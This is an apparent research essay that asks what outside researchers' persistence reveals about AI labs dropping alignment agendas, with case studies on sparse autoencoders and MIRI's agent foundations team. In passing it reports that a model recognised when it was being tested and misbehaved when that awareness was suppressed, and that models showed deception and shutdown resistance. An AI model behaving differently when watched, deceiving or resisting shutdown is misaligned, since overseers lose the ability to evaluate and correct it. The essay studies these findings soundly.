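Adding more outsiders helps surprisingly little. If 70 of 100 stubborn outsiders stayed, the ratio would be about 4.6. Ten open-minded people give a ratio of 320, and matching that would take about 380 stubborn outsiders, more than almost any alignment agenda has.

The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which they rarely do. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the precision and value of information from dependent sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit tends to be remarkably low. A common formula for the effective number is:

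*effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Here k is the number of people and r is the average correlation between their judgments. Ten people with an average correlation of 0.44 count as about two independent people. Adding more people with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1 ÷ r, or about 2.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a similarly high correlation, 0.39, among nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli assessed their errors against the majority view of 100 people. Together the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation among people who work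 on the same alignment agenda, but outsiders who share an adviser, an office and a funder could well be as alike as models from rival companies.

There is some evidence that the problem affects human scientists. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, checked published claims about how drugs affect genes against a large set of automated experiments. Papers that shared an author agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. Claims were also less likely to replicate if they came from communities where a few authors wrote many of the papers and everyone used similar methods. This is a correlation, and such communities may differ in other ways, but it is a reason to give less weight to agreement among close colleagues.

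If the ten open-minded outsiders count as only two independent people, a rough correction is to divide the exponents in the calculation by five. The ratio then falls from 320 to about 3, and confidence from 99.7% to 76%. That ratio is still higher than the 1.2 from ten fully independent people who would probably have stayed anyway. The outsiders' readiness to quit matters more than their number, so an observer with limited time should use it to find out what would make them leave.

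### What the outsiders' results show

These ratios concern why the lab left. Estimating what the lab would have achieved by staying requires looking at what the outside researchers found, and their failures and successes are not equally informative.

Suppose that a small group has a 10% chance of a strong result within three years if the agenda is still promising, and a 1% chance if it is nearly exhausted. If the group gets no strong result, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or 0.91, which is very weak evidence against the agenda because the group was likely to fail in either case. If it gets one, the ratio is 10 in the agenda's favour. Work by a smaller, poorer group can therefore show that there was something left to find, though not how far the lab would have got.

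Bao and colleagues recount that before AlexNet, most of the machine learning community thought deep neural networks were computationally impractical and lacked theoretical elegance. AlexNet's performance on one set of photographs refuted the first objection but didn't address the second. Whether a result proves a lab wrong likewise depends on what the lab claimed. One real improvement refutes the claim that nobody could improve on a method. But if the lab said only that the method was a poor use of twenty engineers, an improvement that took outsiders five years may even support its decision.

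The result also has to be real, because when many small groups each try many ideas, somebody will get an impressive number by luck. Danchev and colleagues found that drug claims reported in a single paper replicated 19% more often than expected by chance, compared with 45.5% for the claims with the strongest support, which came from about seven papers on average. An observer should wait for a separate team to reproduce a surprising success before treating it as a refutation.

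### Better comparisons and what they cost

The easiest improvement is to ask outside researchers, while the lab is still working on the agenda, what would make them stop. They could also estimate the chance that they would still be working on it a year after a specified bad result. These estimates would replace the guesses of 0.60 and 0.20 in the calculation above.

*Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021) reports a similar case. Before other teams repeated a set of experiments, 1,096 psychologists read summaries of them and estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. Some, chosen at random, also predicted how far they would change their minds. After the replications, the psychologists changed their beliefs about as much as predicted, but less than they should have if they trusted the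 results.

This suggests that researchers can forecast their own reactions fairly well. But abandoning your own career plan is much harder than lowering your opinion of someone else's experiment, so researchers probably overestimate how likely they are to quit. The survey might take each person half an hour. The main difficulty is that nobody knows which agenda a lab will drop next, so the survey would have to cover most of them and be repeated every year or two.

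When a lab drops an agenda, other events around the same time may also lead outside researchers to leave it. A difference-in-differences comparison helps separate these effects by taking the change in the share of outsiders who leave dropped agendas and subtracting the change over the same period for similar agendas that no lab dropped. If the share who leave within two years rises by 30 percentage points for dropped agendas and by 20 for the others, the drops account for about 10 points, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. Comparing drops that followed published negative results with drops that didn't would also help estimate how readily outsiders respond to evidence.

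Rohner and colleagues checked that assumption by confirming that their two groups of American papers had followed similar paths from 2020 to 2024, and by using British papers as a second comparison. Papers from the heavily federally funded universities fell about 3 points behind the British papers, while other American papers showed no change relative to the British ones. Alignment researchers would want at least one distant comparison like this, because researchers who left an agenda may have joined the most similar ones.

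The main difficulty is getting a large enough sample. Rohner and colleagues had 28,081 working papers and still found an effect near the edge of what they could detect. Five dropped agendas and five similar ones, with 40 outsiders each, would give 200 people on each side. If everyone decided independently, that would be just enough to distinguish a ten-point difference in the share who stayed from chance. If people on the same agenda tended to decide alike, the comparison would need many more agendas, and tracing even 400 people by name would probably take someone months.

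Applicants just above and just below a funder's cut-off are much alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the money. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) used this design to study junior scientists who applied for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health between 1990 and 2005. The grant was worth $1.3 million over five years on average, and the two groups had looked the same beforehand on everything the researchers measured. Narrowly missing the grant added about a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's records over the next ten years. This directly measures people leaving for lack of money, although some of them may have continued their research elsewhere.

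Over the first five years, 16.1% of papers by those who kept applying were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. The rejection may have raised the average of those who remained by driving out weaker or less determined scientists. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The gap shrank but didn't close. Outsiders who have kept working on a dropped agenda through a period of little funding may therefore be better researchers than their critics assume, though they may still be wrong about the agenda.

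Narrowly missing a grant can affect a researcher's funding long after that grant would have ended. In a competition described in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, applicants just above the funding cutoff later received more than twice as much money as those just below it, partly because the losing applicants stopped competing. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports that early winners have an advantage across several funders and countries. However, among one group of American scientists who remained active, the gap in funding from one agency closed after five years. Because the results vary, we can't assume the effect is the same size in alignment research as in another field.

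The same comparison among applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund would take little more than some months of tracing people, but the fund would have to share its rankings and the names of applicants it didn't fund. There may also be only a few dozen applicants close to the funding cutoff. The comparison would show how many people leave when they lose funding, but not why a lab dropped an agenda.

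A grant lottery removes most doubt about whether the applicants who got funding and those who didn't were alike. The British Academy awards its Small Research Grants by lottery among the applications its fellows judge good enough. According to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*, more than 40 of the recipients are independent researchers, for whom one grant may decide whether they continue. The British Academy has extended the trial, partly to learn about longer-term outcomes.

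New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award one type of grant since 2013. A comparison of 88 applicants, followed for just under four years on average, was inconclusive about whether the money increased output. The results were consistent with winners publishing anywhere from a third less than losers to almost 40% more. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared winners and losers in Britain, adjusting for differences between applicants instead of using a lottery. It found no difference in publications or citations, though winners had much higher research income afterwards. Perhaps a single grant has little effect on an established researcher's output. Neither comparison resembles the difference between a student with a few chips and a lab with thousands, so they give little reason to expect outsiders to match a lab.

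In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) worked out what a trial comparing lotteries with committee decisions would need, using the example of a British programme that funds evaluations of medical treatments. To detect a moderate improvement in benefit to patients, the trial would need 1,320 applications, which the funder would take 7.3 years to collect. The results would arrive around year 17. The trial might cost £1 million, not counting the grants, which the funder would have paid out anyway.

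It takes less time to observe whether people stay on an agenda than whether patients benefit. Suppose that half of the applicants who lose a lottery are still working on their agenda two years later. A funder would need about 120 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 70% among the winners. Manifund alone made more grants than that in 2025. A lottery across all of alignment is therefore feasible within a few years, but one restricted to a single dropped agenda isn't. Funders would also have to leave some good projects unfunded by chance, and some applicants would object. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* reports a survey in which a quarter of New Zealand's applicants thought a lottery inappropriate even for small, deliberately risky grants. Support was higher among those who had won.

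*Judging results without names.* A comparison of the outsiders' work with the lab's would show more if the judges didn't know who had done which, because knowing can bias them. *Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals* reviews many studies in which higher-status academics received more favourable evaluations. A paper from a famous lab may therefore seem stronger than the same paper from a small university, and work on a dropped agenda may seem weaker to someone who knows the lab dropped it.

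The remedy is to remove names, affiliations and acknowledgements, mix the outsiders' papers with the lab's earlier ones, and ask experts how much each result should change their opinion of the agenda. This might take each expert a few days. But the field is so small that many experts will recognise the authors anyway, and an experiment on a very large model suggests that a lab ran it. It would help to ask the experts to guess who wrote each paper, and to report the scores with and without the papers they guessed correctly. Experts from neighbouring fields would recognise fewer authors, but they would also be less able to tell which results matter.

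### A checklist for claims based on persistence

1. Decide whether the claim is about why the lab left or whether the agenda works. For the second, ignore the number of stayers and look at what they found.
2. Find out whether the observer listed the outsiders before checking who had stayed, and how many people stayed on similar agendas that no lab dropped.
3. Check that the stayers have seen the lab's evidence and answered it in print. Ask former staff whether the lab had unpublished results.
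4. Look for signs that the stayers would have quit if the evidence had been bad, such as a condition stated in advance or an earlier project they abandoned. Without such signs, treat their staying as almost no evidence.
5. Count independent judgments instead of people. Colleagues who share an adviser, a funder or most of their co-authors may be worth little more than one.
6. Ask the leavers why they left, and separate those who lost their funding, took a job or followed the lab from those whom the results persuaded.
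7. If outsiders report a strong new result, check that another team has reproduced it, and that it contradicts what the lab actually said.

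## Sparse autoencoders after Google DeepMind's 2025 decision

Labs rarely give as full an explanation for stopping work on an agenda as Google DeepMind did in March 2025. Its interpretability team published the disappointing experiment, its reasons for giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and its doubts about how much the experiment proved. Other researchers replied publicly. Because outsiders had most of the lab's evidence, this should be one of the better cases for the control-group argument.

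### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of a few thousand numbers called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that popularised sparse autoencoders in 2023, describes a neuron in a small model that was active in many unrelated contexts, including academic citations. Neurons like this make it hard to understand a network one neuron at a time, as researchers once hoped to do.

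The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. In an example from *The Story So Far*, an article in Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Someone watching only neuron 1 would see it respond to both cats and chairs and couldn't make sense of it.

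A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing.

1. It takes the activations for one word at one layer.
2. An encoder converts them into a much longer list, in which each entry is the strength of one "feature". Some of Google DeepMind's autoencoders had about 131,000 features.
3. For any given word nearly all the entries are zero, so only a few features are active.
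4. A decoder multiplies each active feature by that feature's own fixed pattern of activations and adds up the results, which should closely match the original list.

In simplified form, training minimises:

*loss = (activations − reconstruction)² + λ × number of active features*

The constant λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up in order to use fewer features.

Researchers don't choose which features a sparse autoencoder learns. They name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and an unreadable list of numbers might then become "strongly about law, slightly about money". Because the method needs no labels, it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. According to Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, many people also hoped that sparse autoencoders would be a step towards "enumerative safety", which relies on an exhaustive and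 accurate account of what a model computes. A safety team could search such an account for signs of deception.

Serious shortcomings in sparse autoencoders were public well before Google DeepMind's decision. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing a model's activations at a single layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes the model about as bad at predicting the next word as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Another problem was "feature absorption", in which a general feature doesn't activate in cases that a more specific one covers. For example, a feature for dogs might not activate for poodles if poodles have their own feature.

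### The experiment on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress mostly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team admits that it was unclear what a better score meant. The team therefore looked for a task that mattered to people with no interest in interpretability, and chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot.

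The standard tool for detecting harmful requests is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared linear probes with sparse probes, which work the same way but use only a few of an autoencoder's features. They expected sparse probes to classify unfamiliar requests more accurately, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful concepts has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

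They used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models, with 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to comply, such as asking it to play a role. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked, for example, how many words it had. Another 3,850 prompts were out of distribution, meaning they came from different datasets and used tricks that were not in the training data, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a harmful text.

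The linear probes almost always rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, with a probability of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features they fitted it well but did worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probes.

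It is less clear how much worse the sparse probes performed. Smith and colleagues call the 20-feature probes distinctly worse in their summary, but in their detailed results they report that using five or more features largely closed the gap, though a small one generally remained. A separate test suggests that some of the loss arose because the autoencoder's reconstruction had evidently lost information the probes needed. When the team trained linear probes on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, scores fell by at most about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones they fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoders and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones.

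The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar accidental differences before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probes. The published scores therefore understate what the autoencoders contributed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar study at about the same time and used simpler methods to find such flaws.

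### What the team concluded, and what its critics disputed

Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but said these alone did not justify a change of direction. Other groups had recently reported similar failures at probing, unlearning and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). The few clear successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks. The team concluded from the combined evidence that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and that the field had probably invested too much in them.

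The team planned to keep sparse autoencoders as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour, and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on the main flaws. It did not say that they were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. The team couldn't tell why the probes had failed. The autoencoders may have learned the concept of harmful intent badly, or the model may have no single concept of it to learn. In an exchange that Marks copied into the comments, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said its members disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved.

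One commenter thought the test was unfair to sparse autoencoders because a linear probe is close to ideal for finding a concept when there are clean, labelled examples of it, while an autoencoder has already discarded some information. Autoencoders are meant to find the model's own concepts, and its concept of harm may differ slightly from the labellers'. The commenter suggested predicting what the model would do next, such as whether it would refuse a request, because the model's own concepts should matter more there.

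Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce sparse probes that cope better with unfamiliar prompts. In that case, the result counts as much against a theory about simple classifiers, or against interpretability in general, as against sparse autoencoders. Marks preferred tests in which a person uses their understanding of the features. In an earlier project, Marks's team had a classifier that guessed people's occupations from short biographies, relying partly on gender. The team removed features that seemed to represent gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Marks conceded that the task was easier than it had seemed, because deleting gendered words also works well.

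Tom McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability research company, objected that learning without labels is the only way to discover something new. Nanda agreed that discovery remained promising, but replied that people had originally hoped for a complete and crisp account of a model's concepts, and that such an account should have done better on the harmful requests. The critics make reasonable objections, but they mostly defend a more modest use of sparse autoencoders than the one that had attracted so much investment, and Smith and colleagues had endorsed much the same use.

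### What outsiders did next

Work on sparse autoencoders continued. Arb Research estimated that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents worked on what it called sparse coding in 2025. It described the funders as "everyone, roughly", much as it had in 2024. It also listed 44 outputs, but that number can't be compared with those in earlier editions because Arb searched much more widely for the 2025 edition. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026.

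The list also doesn't show how many outsiders kept working on the agenda after the decision. It starts nearly four months before the decision, and Smith and colleagues had already cited at least three of its 44 entries in their post. At least three of the nine people Arb names for the agenda also work at other major labs: Leo Gao at OpenAI, and Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen at Anthropic.

Judging by their titles, about nine of the outputs test or criticise the method rather than defend it. One reports that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and another that they do not find a single natural set of concepts. Perhaps three answer a known complaint, including one that argues that sparse autoencoders are good for steering if researchers select the right features. Most of the others are attempts to improve autoencoders or apply them, for example to images or to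 models that reason step by step. A researcher who documents the method's flaws is still working on the agenda, but may agree with everything Google DeepMind wrote. Smith and colleagues had asked for more work of that kind.

Separating stayers from newcomers requires looking at individuals. Gonçalo Paulo is probably a stayer. Smith and colleagues used a method for explaining features automatically from a 2024 paper whose lead author was Paulo, and Arb's list for 2025 has four outputs with Paulo's name first. But the list does not date them, so confirming this would require checking that Paulo started at least one after March. Researchers who first used autoencoders on images or reasoning models in 2025 would be newcomers, and their choice is weak evidence about the decision because many may have just wanted a convenient tool.

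McGrath, who worked outside the lab and publicly disagreed with it, co-wrote one of the 2025 papers on the list, about how sparse autoencoders behave as they grow. By November 2026, McGrath had also co-written a paper arguing that researchers can study neurons directly. A count of researchers still working on sparse autoencoders would therefore have included McGrath at the end of 2025, but might not a year later.

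### Why these outsiders are a poor control group

Many of these outsiders worked with the team that made the decision. Nanda co-authored at least two of Arb's 44 outputs. Another output, on how a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person or thing, came from a project that Google DeepMind's team supervised through the training programme MATS. When a supervisor loses interest in a method, a trainee may choose another topic without having judged the old one.

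Google DeepMind also reduced the cost of continuing this research. Training sparse autoencoders for a large model is expensive, and the lab had released a ready-made collection, Gemma Scope, for its open models. It announced a successor in December 2025, nine months after lowering the priority of the research. Academics without funding for large-scale training can use such a collection for small projects, which they would have less reason to pursue if every team had to train its own autoencoders.

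Other leading labs continued this work, so outsiders could still hope to be hired to do it. In 2025, Anthropic published research that used cross-layer transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders, to trace how a model arrives at an answer. Google DeepMind itself credits this technique with showing that a model plans ahead.

Besides stopping its own work, Google DeepMind advised others to change theirs. In March it said the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it called on researchers in industry and academia to join a new programme, and Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Outside researchers who then stopped working on sparse autoencoders may have been following this advice, which would be a clear case of spillover.

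Under the pragmatic approach, a team starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a measurable "proxy task" on today's models. It tries simple methods before complicated ones, and normally gives open-ended exploration about two weeks before checking whether it has produced results. The team's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests but had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed this awareness by altering the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The most effective method used the difference between a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had put a lot of effort into, did no better.

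The team's reasons for the wider change included better opportunities as well as disappointing results. Models had begun to show behaviour worth studying, such as deception and resistance to being shut down, and the older methods struggled with it. The team denied that it needed to prove its usefulness to Google, and pointed to people outside the companies who had argued for a similar approach. But its account of sparse autoencoders relies much more on results. The team had made a prediction that turned out wrong, and other groups had found similar failures.

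Not everyone followed Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* accepts that the approach is appealing but calls it "quietly broken". A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that planning research around measurable impact would steer people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. The team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did.

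The new programme also makes it harder to count who has stopped working on sparse autoencoders. Arb's 2025 survey, published within three weeks of the team's call, gave pragmatic interpretability its own entry, with 30 to 60 full-time equivalents. One of the three outputs listed in that entry is a study by Marks and colleagues on how to find a model's hidden goal, and Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. Someone doing similar work could appear to have left sparse autoencoder research because their project is now listed under another heading.

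### Neurons as a rival to sparse autoencoders

The results since 2025 are mixed. Sparse autoencoders still seem good for discovery. One study, which Google DeepMind acknowledged in a footnote to its post, found that they also make better classifiers of personal information, though they did worse when all the data was in English. But nobody seems to have shown that they regularly beat simpler methods when researchers already know what they are looking for, and researchers in a new line of work question why anyone needs them at all.

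Researchers built sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed unreadable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that describing a model's activity takes about as few active neurons as active autoencoder features. They then used neurons to trace the circuits responsible for particular behaviour. Because neurons are part of the model, this method needs no second network and introduces no reconstruction error.

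In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, was one of the two people who found the original example of it, in which an image model seemed to hide information about cars among neurons for dogs. Cammarata now thinks that nothing in the network uses this supposedly hidden information, and that many neurons that appear to do unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded from it. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

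Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90% of these halves in one language model have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In contrast, when Anthropic tested neurons in a much smaller model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata's figures are preliminary, and depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single function.

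The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. In one test on a model that uses only some groups of its neurons for each word, the researchers kept about the strongest 8% of neurons in the chosen groups, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models. Goodfire's figure had left out a group of neurons that is always active, and including it raises the share to about 18%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per word and the largest about 286,000. Nobody could follow that many by hand, however clear each one was, though explaining one particular behaviour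 may take far fewer. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different problem. Safety researchers want to understand unexpected behaviour in new situations, so it matters which prompts the researchers tested.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, supports part of Cammarata's case. It examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a Gospel, but adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is consistent with Cammarata's conclusion but doesn't confirm the 90% estimate, because it measures something different.

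Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Similar classifiers also outperformed sparse autoencoders in 2025. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. None of this required training an autoencoder. If these results hold for larger models, sparse autoencoders may lose even some of the uses that Google DeepMind thought worth keeping.

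### What their staying shows about the decision

The published record is evidence against a face-value reading of the control-group argument, in which Google DeepMind probably left for reasons of its own, since many outsiders stayed. The team tested the method on a task they thought would suit it, and it performed worse than the alternative. Better opportunities may also have made it easier to leave.

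Outsiders could accept that evidence and still stay, because the team had told them that sparse autoencoders were useful for some purposes and that better ones were worth pursuing. "Too many people work on this" is advice for some of them to leave, not all. Suppose each outsider would stay with probability 0.75 after an opportunity-driven drop and 0.70 after an evidence-driven one as mild as this. If seven of ten stayed, the likelihood ratio would be:

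*(0.75 ÷ 0.70)⁷ × (0.25 ÷ 0.30)³ ≈ 0.94*

Someone who began with even odds would learn almost nothing, ending up 48% confident that the lab had left for its own reasons. The probabilities are invented, but a more exact count of the researchers who stayed would hardly help as long as the two probabilities are this close.

The outside researchers' findings are a better guide to whether Google DeepMind should have kept working on sparse autoencoders. The lab had predicted some successes, so a single one would not refute its claim. Refuting it would require sparse autoencoders that beat simple methods on a range of important tasks, and 20 months later there is little sign of them. On this evidence, the lab probably lost little by moving its staff to other work.

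Cammarata, like Google DeepMind's team, thinks that researchers may not need sparse autoencoders, but has become much more hopeful about understanding whole networks, the goal that the team gave up. Their agreement about sparse autoencoders therefore doesn't vindicate the team's wider move away from reverse-engineering. Someone who counted only the people still working on sparse autoencoders would treat a researcher who followed Cammarata to neurons as having left the field, and might wrongly conclude that the lab had won the argument.

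## Agent foundations after MIRI closed its team in 2024

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what goal-directed agents are. Researchers try to define exactly what it means for a system to have a goal, hold a belief or trust another system, and hope this will eventually help people design AI that stays safe as it becomes more capable. Because the agenda consists mostly of definitions and theorems, no single experiment like Google DeepMind's could settle whether it is worth pursuing. Its main sponsor for about a decade was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which parted with its whole agent foundations team in June 2024.

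### An agent that can rewrite itself

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and must keep the pressure in a tank below a limit. It takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. One day it gets the chance to replace itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will find plans that the present system can't foresee. It has to argue in general terms:

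1. The successor will act only when it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever these axioms prove is true.
3. So the successor's actions will be safe.

The system can't establish the second step. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, explains the theorem of Martin Löb that stands in the way. Write □φ for "φ is provable". If the axioms prove

*□φ → φ*

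If a system's axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then they already prove φ itself. A system that could prove this for every statement would prove every statement, including that the pressure is low when it is dangerously high. It could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would need a still weaker successor of its own, and after enough rewrites the axioms would be too weak to prove much.

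Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 MIRI draft. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, still cites the draft. An agent "tiles" if it would build successors that keep the properties that matter, as each tile repeats the pattern of the last, even if they differ from it in every other way.

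*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) describes one way around the obstacle. The agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of trying to prove safety directly, which seems to avoid the step from "provable" to "true". Payor notes that someone had suggested this 13 years earlier.

### What MIRI decided, and why

MIRI, a nonprofit rather than a frontier lab, had no chatbot to sell and no unreleased model whose results might have explained the decision, so two common reasons for distrusting a lab's account don't apply. But it believed strongly that little time was left, and since 2023 it had followed a new strategy based on that belief, which put policy and public communication ahead of research.

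In its *June 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI explained that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had originally set up and "sponsored" the team. As AI advanced, they had grown more pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI's leadership considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with separate funds, but decided against both.

MIRI didn't close the team for lack of money. It expected to spend about $5.6 million in 2024 and to finish the year with $16 million, enough for just over two more years.

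Whether MIRI's stated reason is evidence against the agenda depends on how far it reflects a judgment of the mathematics rather than a forecast of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers expected it within ten years, with a median estimate of nine years. If an agenda needs another 15 years, someone who expects such AI in 30 years may think the work well worth funding, while someone who expects it in nine will think the work would finish too late, even if they agree about the mathematics.

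Slow progress also contributed to the closure. Later in 2024, MIRI wrote that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". A MIRI employee answering questions under the newsletter said that the leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee was glad the work existed.

One reader asked why an organisation campaigning for a halt to AI development would stop sponsoring the research that a halt would make time for. This is a good objection to explaining the decision by deadlines alone. The employee replied that MIRI was open to projects that would pay off only after a halt, if it found promising ones that suited it. A footnote to MIRI's earlier strategy update suggests a fuller answer. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should find ways to enhance their intelligence before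 attempting technical alignment. If so, even a long halt would not have persuaded them to fund the team, but their objection applies to nearly all alignment research.

On balance, MIRI seems to have dropped agent foundations mainly to pursue other opportunities, with slow results making the decision easier. Its staff were not unanimous about the new strategy. In another footnote, a staff member called Lisa argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulators.

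In December 2020, Soares wrote that a research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He was referring to a new, engineering-heavy set of projects, not to agent foundations, which MIRI had made its focus in 2013. MIRI kept the agent foundations team the same size through 2021 and 2022 but did not try to expand it.

### Abram Demski's case

Abram Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month when he published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He had spent much of his research time that year dealing with MIRI's decision, then applying for grants and looking for work. A list of people unaffected by that decision should therefore date from before January 2024, not June.

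Several people inside and outside MIRI had told Demski that he would do better to continue roughly the same research than to switch, even though MIRI had just stopped funding it. An organisation can sensibly decide that its money would do more good elsewhere even if a specialist's time would not.

No grant had come through yet, so Demski invited readers to support him with regular small donations on Patreon. He liked the idea of being funded by many people who valued the work, because he would not have to keep justifying it in grant applications. Readers told him he was asking for too little. One pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level then on offer to make a salary, and someone else soon signed up for a new $500 level.

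Demski also wanted to work in public, because secret research at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out and he thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research. If some of that work concerned agent foundations, outsiders had less evidence than MIRI's leaders did, but the former team had most of the evidence.

Demski eventually raised enough in grants and donations to pay for his research in 2025 and 2026, according to his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026). He had enough to live on for longer than that, and was asking for donations towards 2027. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for people applying to work with him, lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, so he is no longer strictly an independent researcher.

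Demski has published two papers on trust since leaving. *Understanding Trust*, which he drafted in 2024, treats self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are known and certain. In the second, *Communication & Trust*, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is more realistic, since a robot that climbs a ladder might fall and damage its processor without choosing to rewrite itself. Demski calls the second paper an incremental improvement.

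He also trained four students in early 2025 through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and two became co-authors of the first paper. He wrote in *Understanding Trust* (2025), which announced the students' final talks, that most of the group planned to continue.

A later project by Demski, for trainees at MATS, replaces proof with degrees of confidence. It uses logical induction, a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. Levine describes it as a market in which each statement has a price, set so that no trader with limited computing power and limited risk can make unlimited profits. In the project, one such market represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents an AI's. The question is when the human market should trust the AI's.

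Demski doesn't name a result in either post that would make him stop. In the January update, he mentions ideas for machine learning research and someone interested in testing them. This may indicate that he is open to other approaches, but it isn't a commitment to leave his own if it fails.

### The rest of the former team

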